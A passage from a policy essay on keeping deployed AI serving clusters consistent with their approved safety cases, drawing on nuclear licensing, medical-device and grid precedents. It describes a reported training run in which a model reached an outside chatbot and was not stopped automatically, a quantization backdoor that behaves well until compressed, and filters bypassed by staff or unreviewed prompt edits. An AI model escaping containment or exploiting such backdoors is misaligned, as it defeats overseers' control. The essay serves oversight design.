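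Each condition on the list also needs a record of what the operator logged and a test of what the system does now. For the routing claim, the record could be daily counts of the requests that reached the cluster and the requests that the filter examined. The test could send every server a harmless marked request that the approved filter always blocks. The counts cover the months between visits, while the test relies less on the operator's honesty. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's guidelines for training recommend keeping transcripts of AI agents' activity in write-once storage, which prevents later edits. An operator could store a serving cluster's counts the same way.

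Every condition on the list needs an owner at the company, with the duty to keep it true and the authority to stop traffic when it fails. The list should name a post as well as a person, because people leave. The owner shouldn't be the person who changes the component that the condition covers. Otherwise, an engineer who loosened a filter during an outage would also be the one certifying its setting.

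### What goes into the approved baseline

Besides these conditions, the approved baseline for the example cluster would contain:

- the number, type and serial numbers of the chips and servers, with the version of their built-in software
- a network diagram and a list of every permitted outside connection, including DNS and maintenance links
- the version and digital fingerprint of the model weights, system prompt and filter (a fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does)
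- the filter's sensitivity, the routing rules and the tools that the model may use
- the posts whose holders may enter the building or log in as administrators
- the expected traffic, the assumed share of dangerous requests and the number of staff on call
- any conditions that the reviewers attached, such as a requirement that the filter also check outgoing answers
- the version of the safety case, the date and the approver's name

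Each entry in the baseline should cite the claim it supports. Without that link, an inspector who finds a newer type of server can report a mismatch but can't tell whether it matters. An entry that supports no claim probably doesn't belong there. The operator will also need a procedure for changing the baseline after approval, or the baseline will soon be out of date.

### The nuclear model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces a system of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) for reactors licensed under Part 52 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A combined licence lets a company build a reactor and then run it if the finished plant meets the criteria in the licence. Together, the criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, as the licence requires. The company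 and the regulator therefore agree on the criteria long before anyone checks the plant against them. Most criteria come from the certified design for that type of reactor, and the rest are specific to the site, according to the NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*.

The company carries out every inspection, test and analysis itself. NRC inspectors check the work on site, and NRC staff review the notice the company submits for each completed item. If the company later learns something that materially alters the basis for a completed item, it must report this and document how it resolved the problem. It must also list any items still unfinished 225 days before it plans to load fuel and explain how it will complete them.

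People whose interests the plant may affect can request a hearing. They must make an initial showing that the plant does not or will not meet a criterion, and that the failure would undermine adequate protection of the public. The equivalent for an AI cluster would be showing that the cluster does not match its safety case and that the mismatch amounts to a material change.

Under section 52.103 of the regulations (eCFR, *Operation under a combined license*), the company may not operate the plant until the NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria. The NRC normally makes this finding shortly before the company loads fuel. The only exception to meeting all the criteria is for interim operation while a hearing is pending, and the NRC must first decide that the public would be adequately protected. The newer licensing rules in Part 53 also forbid operation before the finding (eCFR).

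The AP1000, the type of reactor built at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, has several independent sets of cables serving its safety equipment, so that one fire can't disable them all. One criterion for keeping these sets apart states that in the main control room the "minimum vertical separation is 3 inches", and it requires at least one inch horizontally. It applies to the cables as installed, whatever the drawings show. An inspector can check this with a ruler, without having to judge how fires spread, because specialists had already judged that three inches was enough when they set the criterion. AI has no equally settled figure for how many dangerous requests a filter must stop, so the reviewers of each safety case would have to justify their own.

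ITAAC stop being regulatory requirements once the NRC has made its finding, and separate rules govern later changes to the plant. This limitation matters more for AI than for reactors, because a reactor's cables mostly stay in place, while the example cluster changes every week. The cluster's acceptance conditions would have to remain in force for as long as it serves users.

### Cable separation at Vogtle Unit 3

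Vogtle Unit 3 had to satisfy 398 ITAAC, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation*. Some concerned cable separation. The safety-related cables run through raceways, which are trays and conduits. Utility Dive reported that Georgia Power, the plant's main owner, identified problems with the raceways in late 2020 and judged them significant in January 2021. The company told ENR, a construction trade magazine, that the plant's operator, Southern Nuclear, had investigated and reported the cable problems before the NRC began its special inspection.

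The NRC launched that inspection on 21 June 2021 to find out what had led to the repair work. Its inspectors examined the separation of the cables and whether the raceways could withstand earthquakes. They reported two apparent violations, provisionally rating one as of low to moderate safety significance and the other as of more than very low significance. In November, the NRC finalised two findings and increased its oversight of the unit.

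The NRC also listed among its findings that Southern Nuclear had no quality-control process to verify that workers had dealt with all the separation faults inside a panel. An AI operator could make the same mistake by telling engineers to update the filter on thirteen servers and closing the item when they report it done. The owner of the condition should repeat the original test on all thirteen.

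The cost of correcting the cables is hard to separate from the cost of a project that was already years late. Donald Grace, an outside monitor, estimated in 2021 that each of the two new units would be delayed by a further seven to nine months, but his estimate covered construction as a whole. The NRC made clear that it would not let the company load fuel until the company had finished the repairs and met the licence's criteria.

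In June 2022, NRC inspectors found another failure to maintain cable separation, which affected four valves, and rated its safety significance very low. The company reported all its ITAAC complete on 29 July, and on 3 August the NRC found that the acceptance criteria had been met. The precise criteria gave the company and the regulator a common way to recognise faults, though they didn't prevent them, and the company couldn't start the reactor until it had met them all.

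### Working through OpenAI's claims

OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also makes several claims specific enough to check. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) goes through them stage by stage. The table below turns six of OpenAI's claims into checks. The acceptance conditions, records and tests are illustrative, and neither OpenAI nor a regulator has adopted them. "Control Room" is OpenAI's central system for stopping research jobs, and inference engines are the software that produces a model's output.

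| Claim | Component | Acceptance condition | Record | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training has no live internet access | Network and cloud boundaries, including DNS | No training machine exchanges data with an unapproved outside address through any service | Dated copies of live settings; connection logs | Compare live settings with approved ones; make supervised connection attempts from a sample of machines |
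| Monitoring covers all frontier-model output in research | Inference engines and monitoring system | The number of monitored requests equals the total every day | Both daily counts, in write-once storage | Choose jobs at random and find the monitoring record for each |
| If a model reaches the internet, monitoring alerts security staff and stops the job automatically | Link between monitoring, staff alerts and job control | In every drill, the alert goes out and the job stops without human action, within a set time | Drill log with times | Hold an unannounced drill with a harmless signal |
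| Model output stops within 35 seconds of a stop instruction | Control Room and inference engines | No trial produces output more than 35 seconds after the instruction | Times of each instruction and last output | Stop a sample of jobs at peak load |
| Output stops if Control Room itself fails | Default behaviour of the inference engines | No output after a set delay | Outage log | Hold a planned outage in a separate test area |
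| A model passes a safety review before each new stage | Release procedure | Every model in use has a signed review that predates its use at that stage | Review files and release log | List the models now running and ask for the review of each |

The wording of a condition can affect what inspectors find. If the condition for the internet claim had been "training machines can't open websites", inspectors might have missed the DNS mistake behind September's breach, in which a model sent questions to an outside chatbot.

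The 35-second claim needs a precise start and finish. OpenAI's *Control Room* counts from "a decision to intervene", but a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* counts from the moment Control Room receives the instruction. These starting points may be seconds apart when a monitoring system sends the instruction, and much further apart when people have to decide. The September run failed to stop automatically, which left staff confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

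The test must also define when timing ends, because stopping a job doesn't necessarily end the program that was using the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the program may keep running but can't get any more output. A test that waited for the program to close could fail even if OpenAI's claim was true. Because 35 seconds is a maximum, a single stop that takes 40 seconds disproves the claim, whatever the average. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system.

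A fast stop command also helps little if staff are slow to use it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aimed in August to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If each step took its full time, just over an hour would pass before output stopped, and the stop command would account for about 1 percent of that time. OpenAI may have tightened those targets since, but a safety case that depends on quick intervention still needs an acceptance condition for the whole sequence, from the first sign of trouble to the last output.

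The operator of the example cluster couldn't simply adopt OpenAI's figure. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that Control Room covers research, while OpenAI's public services have their own systems for taking models down. According to Raj, OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because they share a few uniform code paths, whereas research programs are scattered and change often. This placement should also make inspection easier, because inspectors can test a few shared controls instead of examining every research program.

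### Exact descriptions or required performance

A baseline can specify either the exact filter that must run or only how well a filter must perform. Exact descriptions make almost any substitution visible, but they also flag harmless changes. If the baseline specified every operating system file, a routine security patch would produce 1,250 mismatches in one night. Staff who saw that every week would soon stop reading the reports. They might also delay patches to avoid the paperwork, which would make the cluster less safe.

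Performance conditions avoid this problem because the operator can change anything that leaves the result the same. But a test measures only part of what a component does. Suppose the approved filter stopped 990 of 1,000 test prompts, and the ten it missed were of many kinds. A replacement also stops 990, but the ten it misses are the test's only prompts in one language. If half of the day's 500 dangerous requests came in that language, about 250 would get through the replacement, and an inspector who looked only at the test score would have no reason to suspect that the filter had changed.

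For the example cluster, the best baseline specifies the exact model weights, filter, system prompt and routing rules, because there are few of them and a small change to any one can undermine the central claim. The filter also needs performance conditions, since an exact match doesn't prove that a component works in its current surroundings. For ordinary server parts and operating-system patches, the baseline can list approved alternatives or set a required result. The AP1000 criterion similarly fixes the distance between cables but not who makes the trays.

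### When the safety case describes the wrong system

All this assumes that the safety case described the system correctly in the first place. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, killing all fourteen people on board. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry that the British government commissioned from the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air pipe in a compartment that also contained fuel pipes. The danger came partly from the original design and partly from later modifications, including the in-flight refuelling equipment.

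BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Haddon-Cave called it "riddled with errors". The RAF's board of inquiry had already found that it did not correctly categorise the threat from having fuel and hot-air parts in the same compartment. According to the review, the people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, which turned much of the work into paperwork. When BAE Systems handed the case over, a large share of the hazards were still open or unclassified.

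A checklist derived from that safety case would have contained the same mistakes. Inspectors could have confirmed every line without asking what would happen if fuel leaked onto the pipe. Before approving an AI safety case, reviewers therefore also need to start from the site and work back to the claims. They should tour the site, list the components and connections they find, and ask which claim covers each one and what would happen if it failed. In the example cluster, they might find a technician's maintenance link that the safety case omits. The operator would then have to remove the link or extend the argument to cover it before anyone approved the baseline.

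## Keeping as-built records current and deciding which changes need approval

The example cluster starts to differ from its approved baseline with the first repair after approval. Its operator then has to keep an as-built record accurate enough for an inspector to tell what is running today, and decide which changes engineers may make without prior approval. No regulator appears to require such a system for frontier AI. American nuclear plants have used one for decades, and medical device makers can have some future changes approved in advance, so an AI regulator could borrow from both.

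### The records an inspector should find

The table below lists nine proposed records for the example cluster. In the table, a software bill of materials is a list of every software component in a product, with its version and supplier, and a container image is a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run.

| Record | Who creates it | What triggers an update | How to test that it is true |
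|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware inventory | Data-centre technicians | Any installation, repair, move or removal | Pick servers on the floor and find them in the list, then pick entries in the list and find the servers |
| Network diagram | Network engineers | Any new cable, outside link, firewall rule or DNS setting | Generate a map from the live equipment and compare the two |
| Software bill of materials | The build system, automatically | Every new build or patch | Scan a running server and compare what it finds |
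| Fingerprints of weights and container images | The release team | Every release | Recompute the fingerprint from the copy on a server |
| System prompt and filter versions | The team that owns each one | Any edit, including to the filter's sensitivity | Read the live values on a sample of servers |
| Routing rules | Serving engineers | Any edit, including a temporary detour | Send marked requests through every entry point and trace them |
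| Access lists | The security team | Any arrival, departure, change of post or emergency login | Compare the list with current staff records |
| Change log | The deployment system, with the engineer's reasons | Every change, test or experiment | Compare two dated copies of the live settings and look for the entry behind each difference |
| Exceptions | The owner of the affected condition | Any known departure from the baseline | Take mismatches found elsewhere and look for their entries |

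Repairs alone would require frequent updates to the inventory. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78 percent of them to hardware. At the same rate, the example cluster would have three or four hardware faults a day. This is a rough estimate, because serving users strains chips differently from training. Still, if technicians updated the inventory by hand once a month, it would fall about a hundred faults behind between updates.

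Automatic records are more reliable if they capture the right event. A deployment tool usually logs what it sent, so it would record a filter update even for the thirteen servers that were offline. The log should instead count the servers that report back with the new version's fingerprint. The engineer can't close the update until that number reaches 1,250 or someone has entered the missing thirteen as exceptions.

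Each exception needs a reason, an expiry date and the name of whoever accepted it. Without expiry dates, the exceptions gradually become a second baseline that nobody approved.

Some of these records are already compulsory in other fields, under laws that weren't written for AI serving clusters. Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require one for most digital products from December 2027.

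### How American reactors handle changes

The licence of an American reactor rests on a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses showing that it is safe. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), lets the operator change the plant or its procedures without asking the NRC, unless the change would alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any one of eight criteria. In those cases, the operator needs a licence amendment first.

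Staff first check whether a modification counts as a change. It does only if it affects a function that the design relies on, the way staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. This excludes most routine maintenance. For the rest, staff have to write down why none of the eight criteria applies. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) guides inspectors on which changes need this written evaluation and which need prior approval.

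The rule also covers tests and experiments that the safety report doesn't describe. This part would be worth copying because AI companies constantly run experiments on live users. If the operator of the example cluster sent 1 percent of its traffic to a trial version with no filter, that version alone would produce about five harmful answers a day. The daily total would rise from 5 to 9.95, just under the limit, even though the engineers considered the trial temporary.

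At least every 24 months, the operator sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation. For plants with a combined licence, the operator reports at least every six months from the application until the NRC finds that the plant meets its acceptance criteria. The operator keeps records of plant changes until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes, tests and experiments for five years.

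Section 50.71(e) separately requires the operator to keep the safety report up to date. Under its long-standing terms, the operator files a revision every year or within six months of each refuelling outage, with no more than 24 months between revisions. Each revision must cover all changes up to six months before the filing date, and the operator keeps the updated report until the licence ends. A change can therefore take up to 30 months to appear. Section 50.59 allows for this delay by treating the report as if it already included changes that the operator has evaluated since the last revision.

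Thirty months may be tolerable for a reactor, but it is longer than many AI models stay in service. The example cluster needs an as-built record that updates within hours and a revised safety case whenever a material change takes effect.

The NRC may soon loosen its rules. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that a change raises the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions no more than minimally. Operators with an acceptable programme for checking their computer models could also change their methods of evaluation without prior review. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A September proposal would reduce routine reporting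 and record-keeping, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). An AI regulator should hesitate before copying the use of risk estimates, because reactor operators have decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail, whereas attackers can halve an AI filter's success rate in a week.

### Millstone

Northeast Utilities and its regulator badly neglected Section 50.59 at the Millstone power station in Connecticut, where the company ran three reactors. During refuelling, workers move spent fuel into a pool of water that carries away its remaining heat. The safety analysis for Unit 1 assumed that workers would normally move about a third of the fuel and would wait 250 hours after shutdown before starting. For years, they had routinely moved all of the fuel, sometimes starting as little as 65 hours after shutdown.

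George Galatis, a senior engineer at the company, noticed the discrepancy in 1992. He worried that the pool might boil if its cooling failed while it held a full load of hot fuel. After a long struggle with his managers, he petitioned the NRC in August 1995. *Time* magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996. It reported that the shortcut saved about two weeks per refuelling and that replacement power cost the company $500,000 a day, which implies a saving of about $7 million per refuelling.

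NRC staff had known for years that Millstone unloaded whole cores, but had not treated this as a departure from the safety report. Inspectors watched the work but did not routinely compare it with the report. Late in 1995 the NRC amended the licence to allow full unloading, so the practice could evidently be made acceptable. The plant had nonetheless followed it for years without the required review.

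Unit 1 shut down for refuelling in November 1995 and never ran again. The other two units shut down early in 1996, as more differences between the plant and its documents emerged. The NRC ordered the company to have an independent team check its corrections, and required a vote by the commissioners before any restart. In December 1997 it proposed a fine of $2.1 million, its largest up to then. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999.

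On 9 October 1996 the NRC wrote to every company operating a US power reactor. It gave them 120 days to explain, under oath, how they kept each plant consistent with its design basis, meaning the functions its equipment must perform and the limits it must stay within while performing them. They also had to say why they believed their procedures and equipment matched the design basis, and how they found and corrected discrepancies. The NRC also told its inspectors to compare what they saw with the safety report.

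An equipment check would have missed the problem at Millstone, because the mismatch was in how people used the pool. The equivalent at the example cluster might be night staff routinely bypassing the filter whenever traffic peaks. Everyone on the shift would know, but every file would still have the right fingerprint, so an inspector would have to ask the staff how they handle a busy night and compare their answers with the safety case.

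The NRC rewrote section 50.59 in 1999. The earlier test required approval for any "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). Read literally, that covered any change that might increase the probability of an accident, however slightly. The new version lets operators make changes without approval if the increase is no more than minimal, but it leaves them to judge what counts as minimal.

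### A screening test for AI changes

The table below adapts the eight nuclear criteria to a serving cluster. The right-hand column is a draft, and no AI regulator or company has adopted it. If the answer to any question is yes, the operator needs approval before making the change.

| A reactor operator needs approval if the change would... | Draft question for a serving cluster |
|---|---|
| more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed | Will more dangerous requests reach the cluster, for example because new groups of users gain access? |
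| more than minimally increase the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions | Will the filter, routing or monitoring fail more often, or become easier to evade? |
| more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident already analysed | Will a harmful answer do more damage, for example because the model has become more capable? |
| more than minimally increase the consequences of a malfunction | Will a single failure expose more traffic? |
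| make a new type of accident possible | Will the system be able to cause a kind of harm that the safety case doesn't consider? |
| make a malfunction with a new result possible | Will a safeguard be able to fail in a new way, such as letting requests through when it is overloaded? |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Will the change breach or alter an acceptance condition? |
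| depart from the approved method of evaluation | Will the operator measure safety differently, for example with new test prompts? |

"Minimal" should have a numerical threshold. One reasonable choice is half a harmful answer a day, which is a tenth of the example cluster's margin of five.

AI also needs a rule for uncertainty. Reactor engineers can often calculate in advance what a new valve will do, but the effect of a change to a neural network usually has to be measured. If nobody can answer a screening question without a test, the answer should be yes until someone has run the test. Someone other than the person who wants the change should answer the questions.

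Replacing a failed server does not need new approval. The new machine is of an approved type, loads the approved software, and receives no traffic until it has blocked a marked test request. The answer to every screening question is therefore no, and the technician just updates the inventory and the log. A newer type of chip would need closer review, because different chips can round numbers differently and so produce slightly different outputs.

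A change in numerical precision needs approval, or at least tests under a plan that reviewers have already approved, because it can alter the model's behavior. For example, the operator might halve the memory the model's weights need by storing each one in 8 bits instead of 16. Most answers will barely change, but the model might not refuse all the same requests. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and maliciously once someone compresses it. The change can also be hard to see in the records, because some serving software compresses the weights as it loads them, so the file on disk still matches its approved fingerprint.

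A simple calculation shows that relaxing the filter's threshold fails the test. Suppose users complain that the filter blocks harmless questions, and an engineer lowers its sensitivity until it stops 98.5 percent of dangerous requests instead of 99. The expected number of harmful answers rises from 5 to 7.5 a day. That is still within the limit, but the increase is five times the minimal amount, and the new blocking rate falls short of the 99 percent acceptance condition. Tightening the threshold is normally safe, and the operator could do it first and report it afterwards. Nuclear operators have a similar freedom in an emergency. They may depart from a licence condition if the public needs immediate protection, no adequate step within the licence is apparent, and a senior licensed operator approves.

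Enabling a tool that sends email requires approval no matter how well the filter works. The safety case is based on a count of harmful answers, but a model with email could send fraudulent messages to thousands of people while giving only one answer. The operator would have to add a new claim and new evidence to the safety case.

Buhl and colleagues sketch another threshold, which would allow further training with up to 10 percent of the computing power used in the original training run. An inspector can check this from the training logs, but a small amount of training on a dangerous skill could matter more than a large amount on politeness.

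### The unauthorised change to Grok

A screening test works only on changes that someone submits. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed and posted examples. The next day xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, violated company policy, and bypassed the existing review process.

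The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. Review was already required, so the important promise was to make unreviewed changes technically impossible. In the example cluster, servers could reject any prompt that lacks digital signatures from two people. Every few minutes, a separate program that the serving engineers can't edit should also compare the live prompt on every server with the approved one and alert the owner of that condition if they differ. An engineer with enough access might get around one of these controls, but would have more trouble getting around both.

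The monitoring program should check the approved prompt file and, for a sample of requests, the complete text that reaches the model, because code can add instructions or other users' posts to that text. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, which xAI traced to an update in code upstream of the chatbot and separate from the language model. The update was active for 16 hours, long enough for the example cluster to answer about 33 million requests.

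### Approving future changes in advance

If every change of precision needs a fresh review, engineers will either wait for weeks or find reasons not to ask for one. Congress gave the FDA an alternative for medical devices in 2022, when it authorised the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. Any other change still needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

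The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together

For example, a manufacturer whose software finds signs of stroke on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan would specify which images to use and how accurate the retrained version must be. It couldn't extend the software to detecting tumours, because the software has to stay within its intended use.

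A plan for the example cluster could cover the change from 16-bit to 8-bit precision. It would name the approved weights and the conversion software, and set the tests and their pass marks. The operator would have to start with no more than twelve servers, the most that could run unfiltered without taking the cluster's average over its limit, and return to the old version automatically if the new one missed any pass mark.

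The size of the tests matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose the filter runs at lower precision too, and its true success rate falls to 98.5 percent. It would still score 99 percent or better about 12 percent of the time on 1,000 dangerous test prompts, but almost never on 10,000. A plan that requires "at least 99 percent" without giving the number of prompts lets the operator choose a test small enough for a substandard filter to pass by luck.

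This approach suits changes that engineers can describe and test beforehand, such as lower precision, security patches and stricter filters. It works poorly for new tools and models, because the main worry about them is behaviour nobody thought to test. Attackers will also look for weaknesses in a new filter as soon as it is live, whereas patients don't try to defeat a stroke detector. Advance approval should therefore expire sooner for an AI system than for a medical device.

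### Safety cases that update themselves

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose updating the safety case as the system changes, using two methods from self-driving cars. They would write the argument in a form that software can check for consistency, and attach measurable indicators to its claims. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software identifies the claims that need attention, and people revise them. In the example cluster, the filter's weekly success rate could be the indicator for the 99 percent claim. The paper applied the method to a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, not to a system in service.

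Zhao goes further towards automation in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, an AAAI-26 paper. Each safety claim becomes a data record with six parts: the property claimed, a description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context in which the claim holds. The evidence includes a fingerprint of the file that engineers tested. If someone replaces the file, the new fingerprint won't match the recorded one, so the old result can't silently carry over to the new version. When one component changes, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it, which would keep the work manageable for a system that changes many times a day.

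Zhao's rules for combining claims are less convincing. In one example, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents that are 95 percent accurate. Engineers add 2,000 documents that are 80 percent accurate, and the software calculates a new figure of 92 percent, the weighted average. That is right for the whole collection, but users don't consult documents evenly. If most questions concern the new material, the accuracy they experience will be closer to 80 percent. The automatic figure is safe to rely on only if someone has checked how people use the system.

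The same chatbot shows the limits of automatic correction. Its error rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, probably because users have begun to ask about topics that its documents don't cover well. The software alerts the engineers because the rate exceeds the approved limit of 3 percent, and it restores the previous version because the rate also exceeds 4 percent. But there's no reason to think that an older version would cover the new topics any better. An automatic rollback makes sense when an update caused the fault, but it could do little about a new method of attack.

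Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept and concedes that the framework works best with evidence that is certain and easy to quantify. For matters such as ethical review, the paper proposes a digitally signed statement from an expert. Neither Zhao nor Cârlan and colleagues report a trial on a deployed frontier system, so nobody yet knows how often such software would raise false alarms or miss important changes. An operator could still link each test result to the fingerprint of the file tested, which is useful without the rest of the framework.

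### When small changes add up

Many small changes could each pass the screening test but together invalidate the safety case. The nuclear rule, section 50.59, is open to this objection because it treats earlier changes as part of the safety report, so operators compare each new change with the plant as they have already altered it.

The nuclear industry's guidance, which the NRC endorsed in 2000, uses a formula to limit how much small changes can add up. An increase in the radiation dose from an accident counts as minimal only if it uses up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit. Each minimal change therefore leaves at least 90 percent of the remaining margin. If the example cluster used this formula, ten changes of the maximum size would raise the expected total from 5 harmful answers a day to about 8.3, and twenty would raise it to about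 9.4. The estimated total would never reach the limit of ten, but hardly any margin would be left to absorb an error in the estimates.

A better rule would measure the total risk added since the last approval. The operator could have a fixed allowance for all unreviewed changes together, say one harmful answer a day, and keep a running total. Once the total reached the allowance, any further change that added risk would need approval, however small. Engineers would also have to submit related changes as a single change, so that nobody could divide a large relaxation of the filter into ten small ones.

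Even a running total can understate the risk, because the effects of separate changes multiply. Suppose traffic grows by 30 percent, a new group of users raises the share of dangerous requests by 20 percent, and an update raises the filter's miss rate from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. Taken separately, these changes would add 1.5, 1 and 2 harmful answers a day to the original 5, for a total of 9.5. Together they produce 780 dangerous requests a day, of which the filter misses about 10.9, putting the cluster over its limit.

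Small effects are also hard to measure one at a time. An increase of half an answer a day means the filter misses 1.1 percent of dangerous requests instead of 1 percent, and the operator would need roughly 40,000 test prompts to detect that reliably. Most teams won't run such a test for every patch, so the entries in the running total will often be guesses. The operator therefore needs to retest the whole system periodically, with current traffic and attack methods, and replace the running total with the measured result. If the measured total is more than one answer a day above the approved figure, the case should go back to its reviewers, even if every change since the last approval passed the screening test.

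## How often to inspect, and how deeply

How often to inspect the example cluster depends on how quickly it can change and how much harm a fault could do before anyone finds it. No rule in force for frontier AI appears to set an interval for comparing a running system with an approved baseline. The intervals in AI laws, such as Illinois's yearly audits, apply to a company's framework or its reports. Older industries inspect at intervals from 35 days to ten years, but their inspections are of very different kinds.

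### Inspection cycles in other industries

The table below compares some of these cycles. The offshore and major-hazard intervals come from British regulations of 2015.

| Regime | Interval | What the check covers | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, engineering inspection | Three years | A sample of important equipment and recent engineering changes | Two or three NRC inspectors |
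| UK nuclear sites, periodic safety review | Normally ten years | The whole safety case, compared with modern standards, operating experience and the ageing of the plant | The operator; the regulator then assesses the review |
| UK offshore oil and gas, safety case review | Five years at most | Whether the argument still holds | The operator |
| UK major-hazard sites, safety report review | Five years at most | Whether the report is still accurate and up to date | The operator |
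| UK major-hazard sites, regulator's visit | One year for the most hazardous sites, unless the regulator has a risk-based programme | Equipment, procedures and management on site | The regulator |
| North American grid, configuration check | 35 days | Software versions, network ports and security patches on the most critical control systems | The grid company |
| North American grid, vulnerability assessment | 15 months, plus a practical test every 36 months for the most critical systems | Weaknesses in security controls | The grid company |

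A five- or ten-year review of a safety case mainly checks the argument. It can find that the fire analysis for an oil platform rests on outdated assumptions, but the documents may not show that a technician fitted the wrong valve last month. British regulators therefore also visit hazardous sites between reviews. The ten-year nuclear cycle is a reasonable precedent for how often to rethink a safety case from the beginning, but not for how often to inspect the equipment.

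The NRC overhauled its reactor inspections in 2026. Its staff proposed merging the engineering inspections into one team inspection a year, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). On 25 March the commissioners approved the smaller, combined inspection but extended the interval from one year to three, as the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records. The new procedure took effect on 1 July.

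This procedure, the NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), typically takes two or three inspectors two weeks, or 175 to 210 hours in all. One sample plan covers four major systems, one modification and one written evaluation of a change in 175 hours. Inspectors concentrate on engineering work from the past four years and favour equipment not recently reviewed. Morgan Lewis describes a shift from confirming that a plant meets its original design basis to checking how well engineers maintain its most important equipment. An AI regulator that copied the new procedure would learn a lot about a few components but wouldn't get a full comparison with the approved baseline.

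The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) justified less inspection partly by the industry's safety record. Over 25 years, the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 percent. Unplanned reactor shutdowns since 2020 have averaged roughly half their rate in the programme's first five years. AI operators have no comparable record, so an AI regulator can't yet justify long intervals on that basis. The NRC also keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. Routine inspection takes about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, and even after an estimated 38 percent cut, someone from the regulator is there to notice problems between team inspections.

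The grid's 35-day check is the closest precedent for comparing a running computer system with its baseline. *CIP-010-4*, the version in force of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard, requires grid companies to record a baseline of the operating system, other software, open network ports and security patches on their more critical control systems. They have 30 days to update the baseline after an authorised change. For the highest-impact systems, they must also check for changes at least every 35 days and investigate any unauthorised ones. An AI operator that copied this list would miss a loosened filter, because the filter's sensitivity is a setting and the list covers only versions, ports and patches.

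NERC's *CIP-010-5* keeps the 35-day interval but no longer requires a comparison with a full baseline. Companies must instead look for unauthorised changes that alter how their security controls behave. NERC made the change because modern control software may run on virtual machines that move between physical servers, as AI serving software often does. This approach would catch the loosened filter if the operator had listed it as a control.

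The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, approved the new standard in March 2026. The standard becomes mandatory on 1 July 2028, though companies may adopt it earlier. FERC (2026) objected to a phrase that would let companies excuse themselves from some requirements when their equipment can't meet them. It ordered NERC to set criteria for these exceptions and to make companies report them. An AI standard would need the same protection, because an operator could otherwise exempt the servers that are hardest to check.

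### How long a mismatch goes unnoticed

Suppose a mismatch begins at a random moment and lasts until an inspector finds it. Inspections take place every T days, and each has the same chance, p, of finding the mismatch. The wait for the next inspection averages T/2. It takes 1/p inspections on average to find the mismatch, so 1/p − 1 of them fail, and each failure adds T days. The mean time before anyone notices is therefore:

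T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

The table below applies this formula to several schedules. For the last column, we assume that the mismatch is the thirteen unfiltered servers, which add about 5.1 harmful answers a day.

| Interval | Chance of detection at each inspection | Mean time unnoticed | Extra harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
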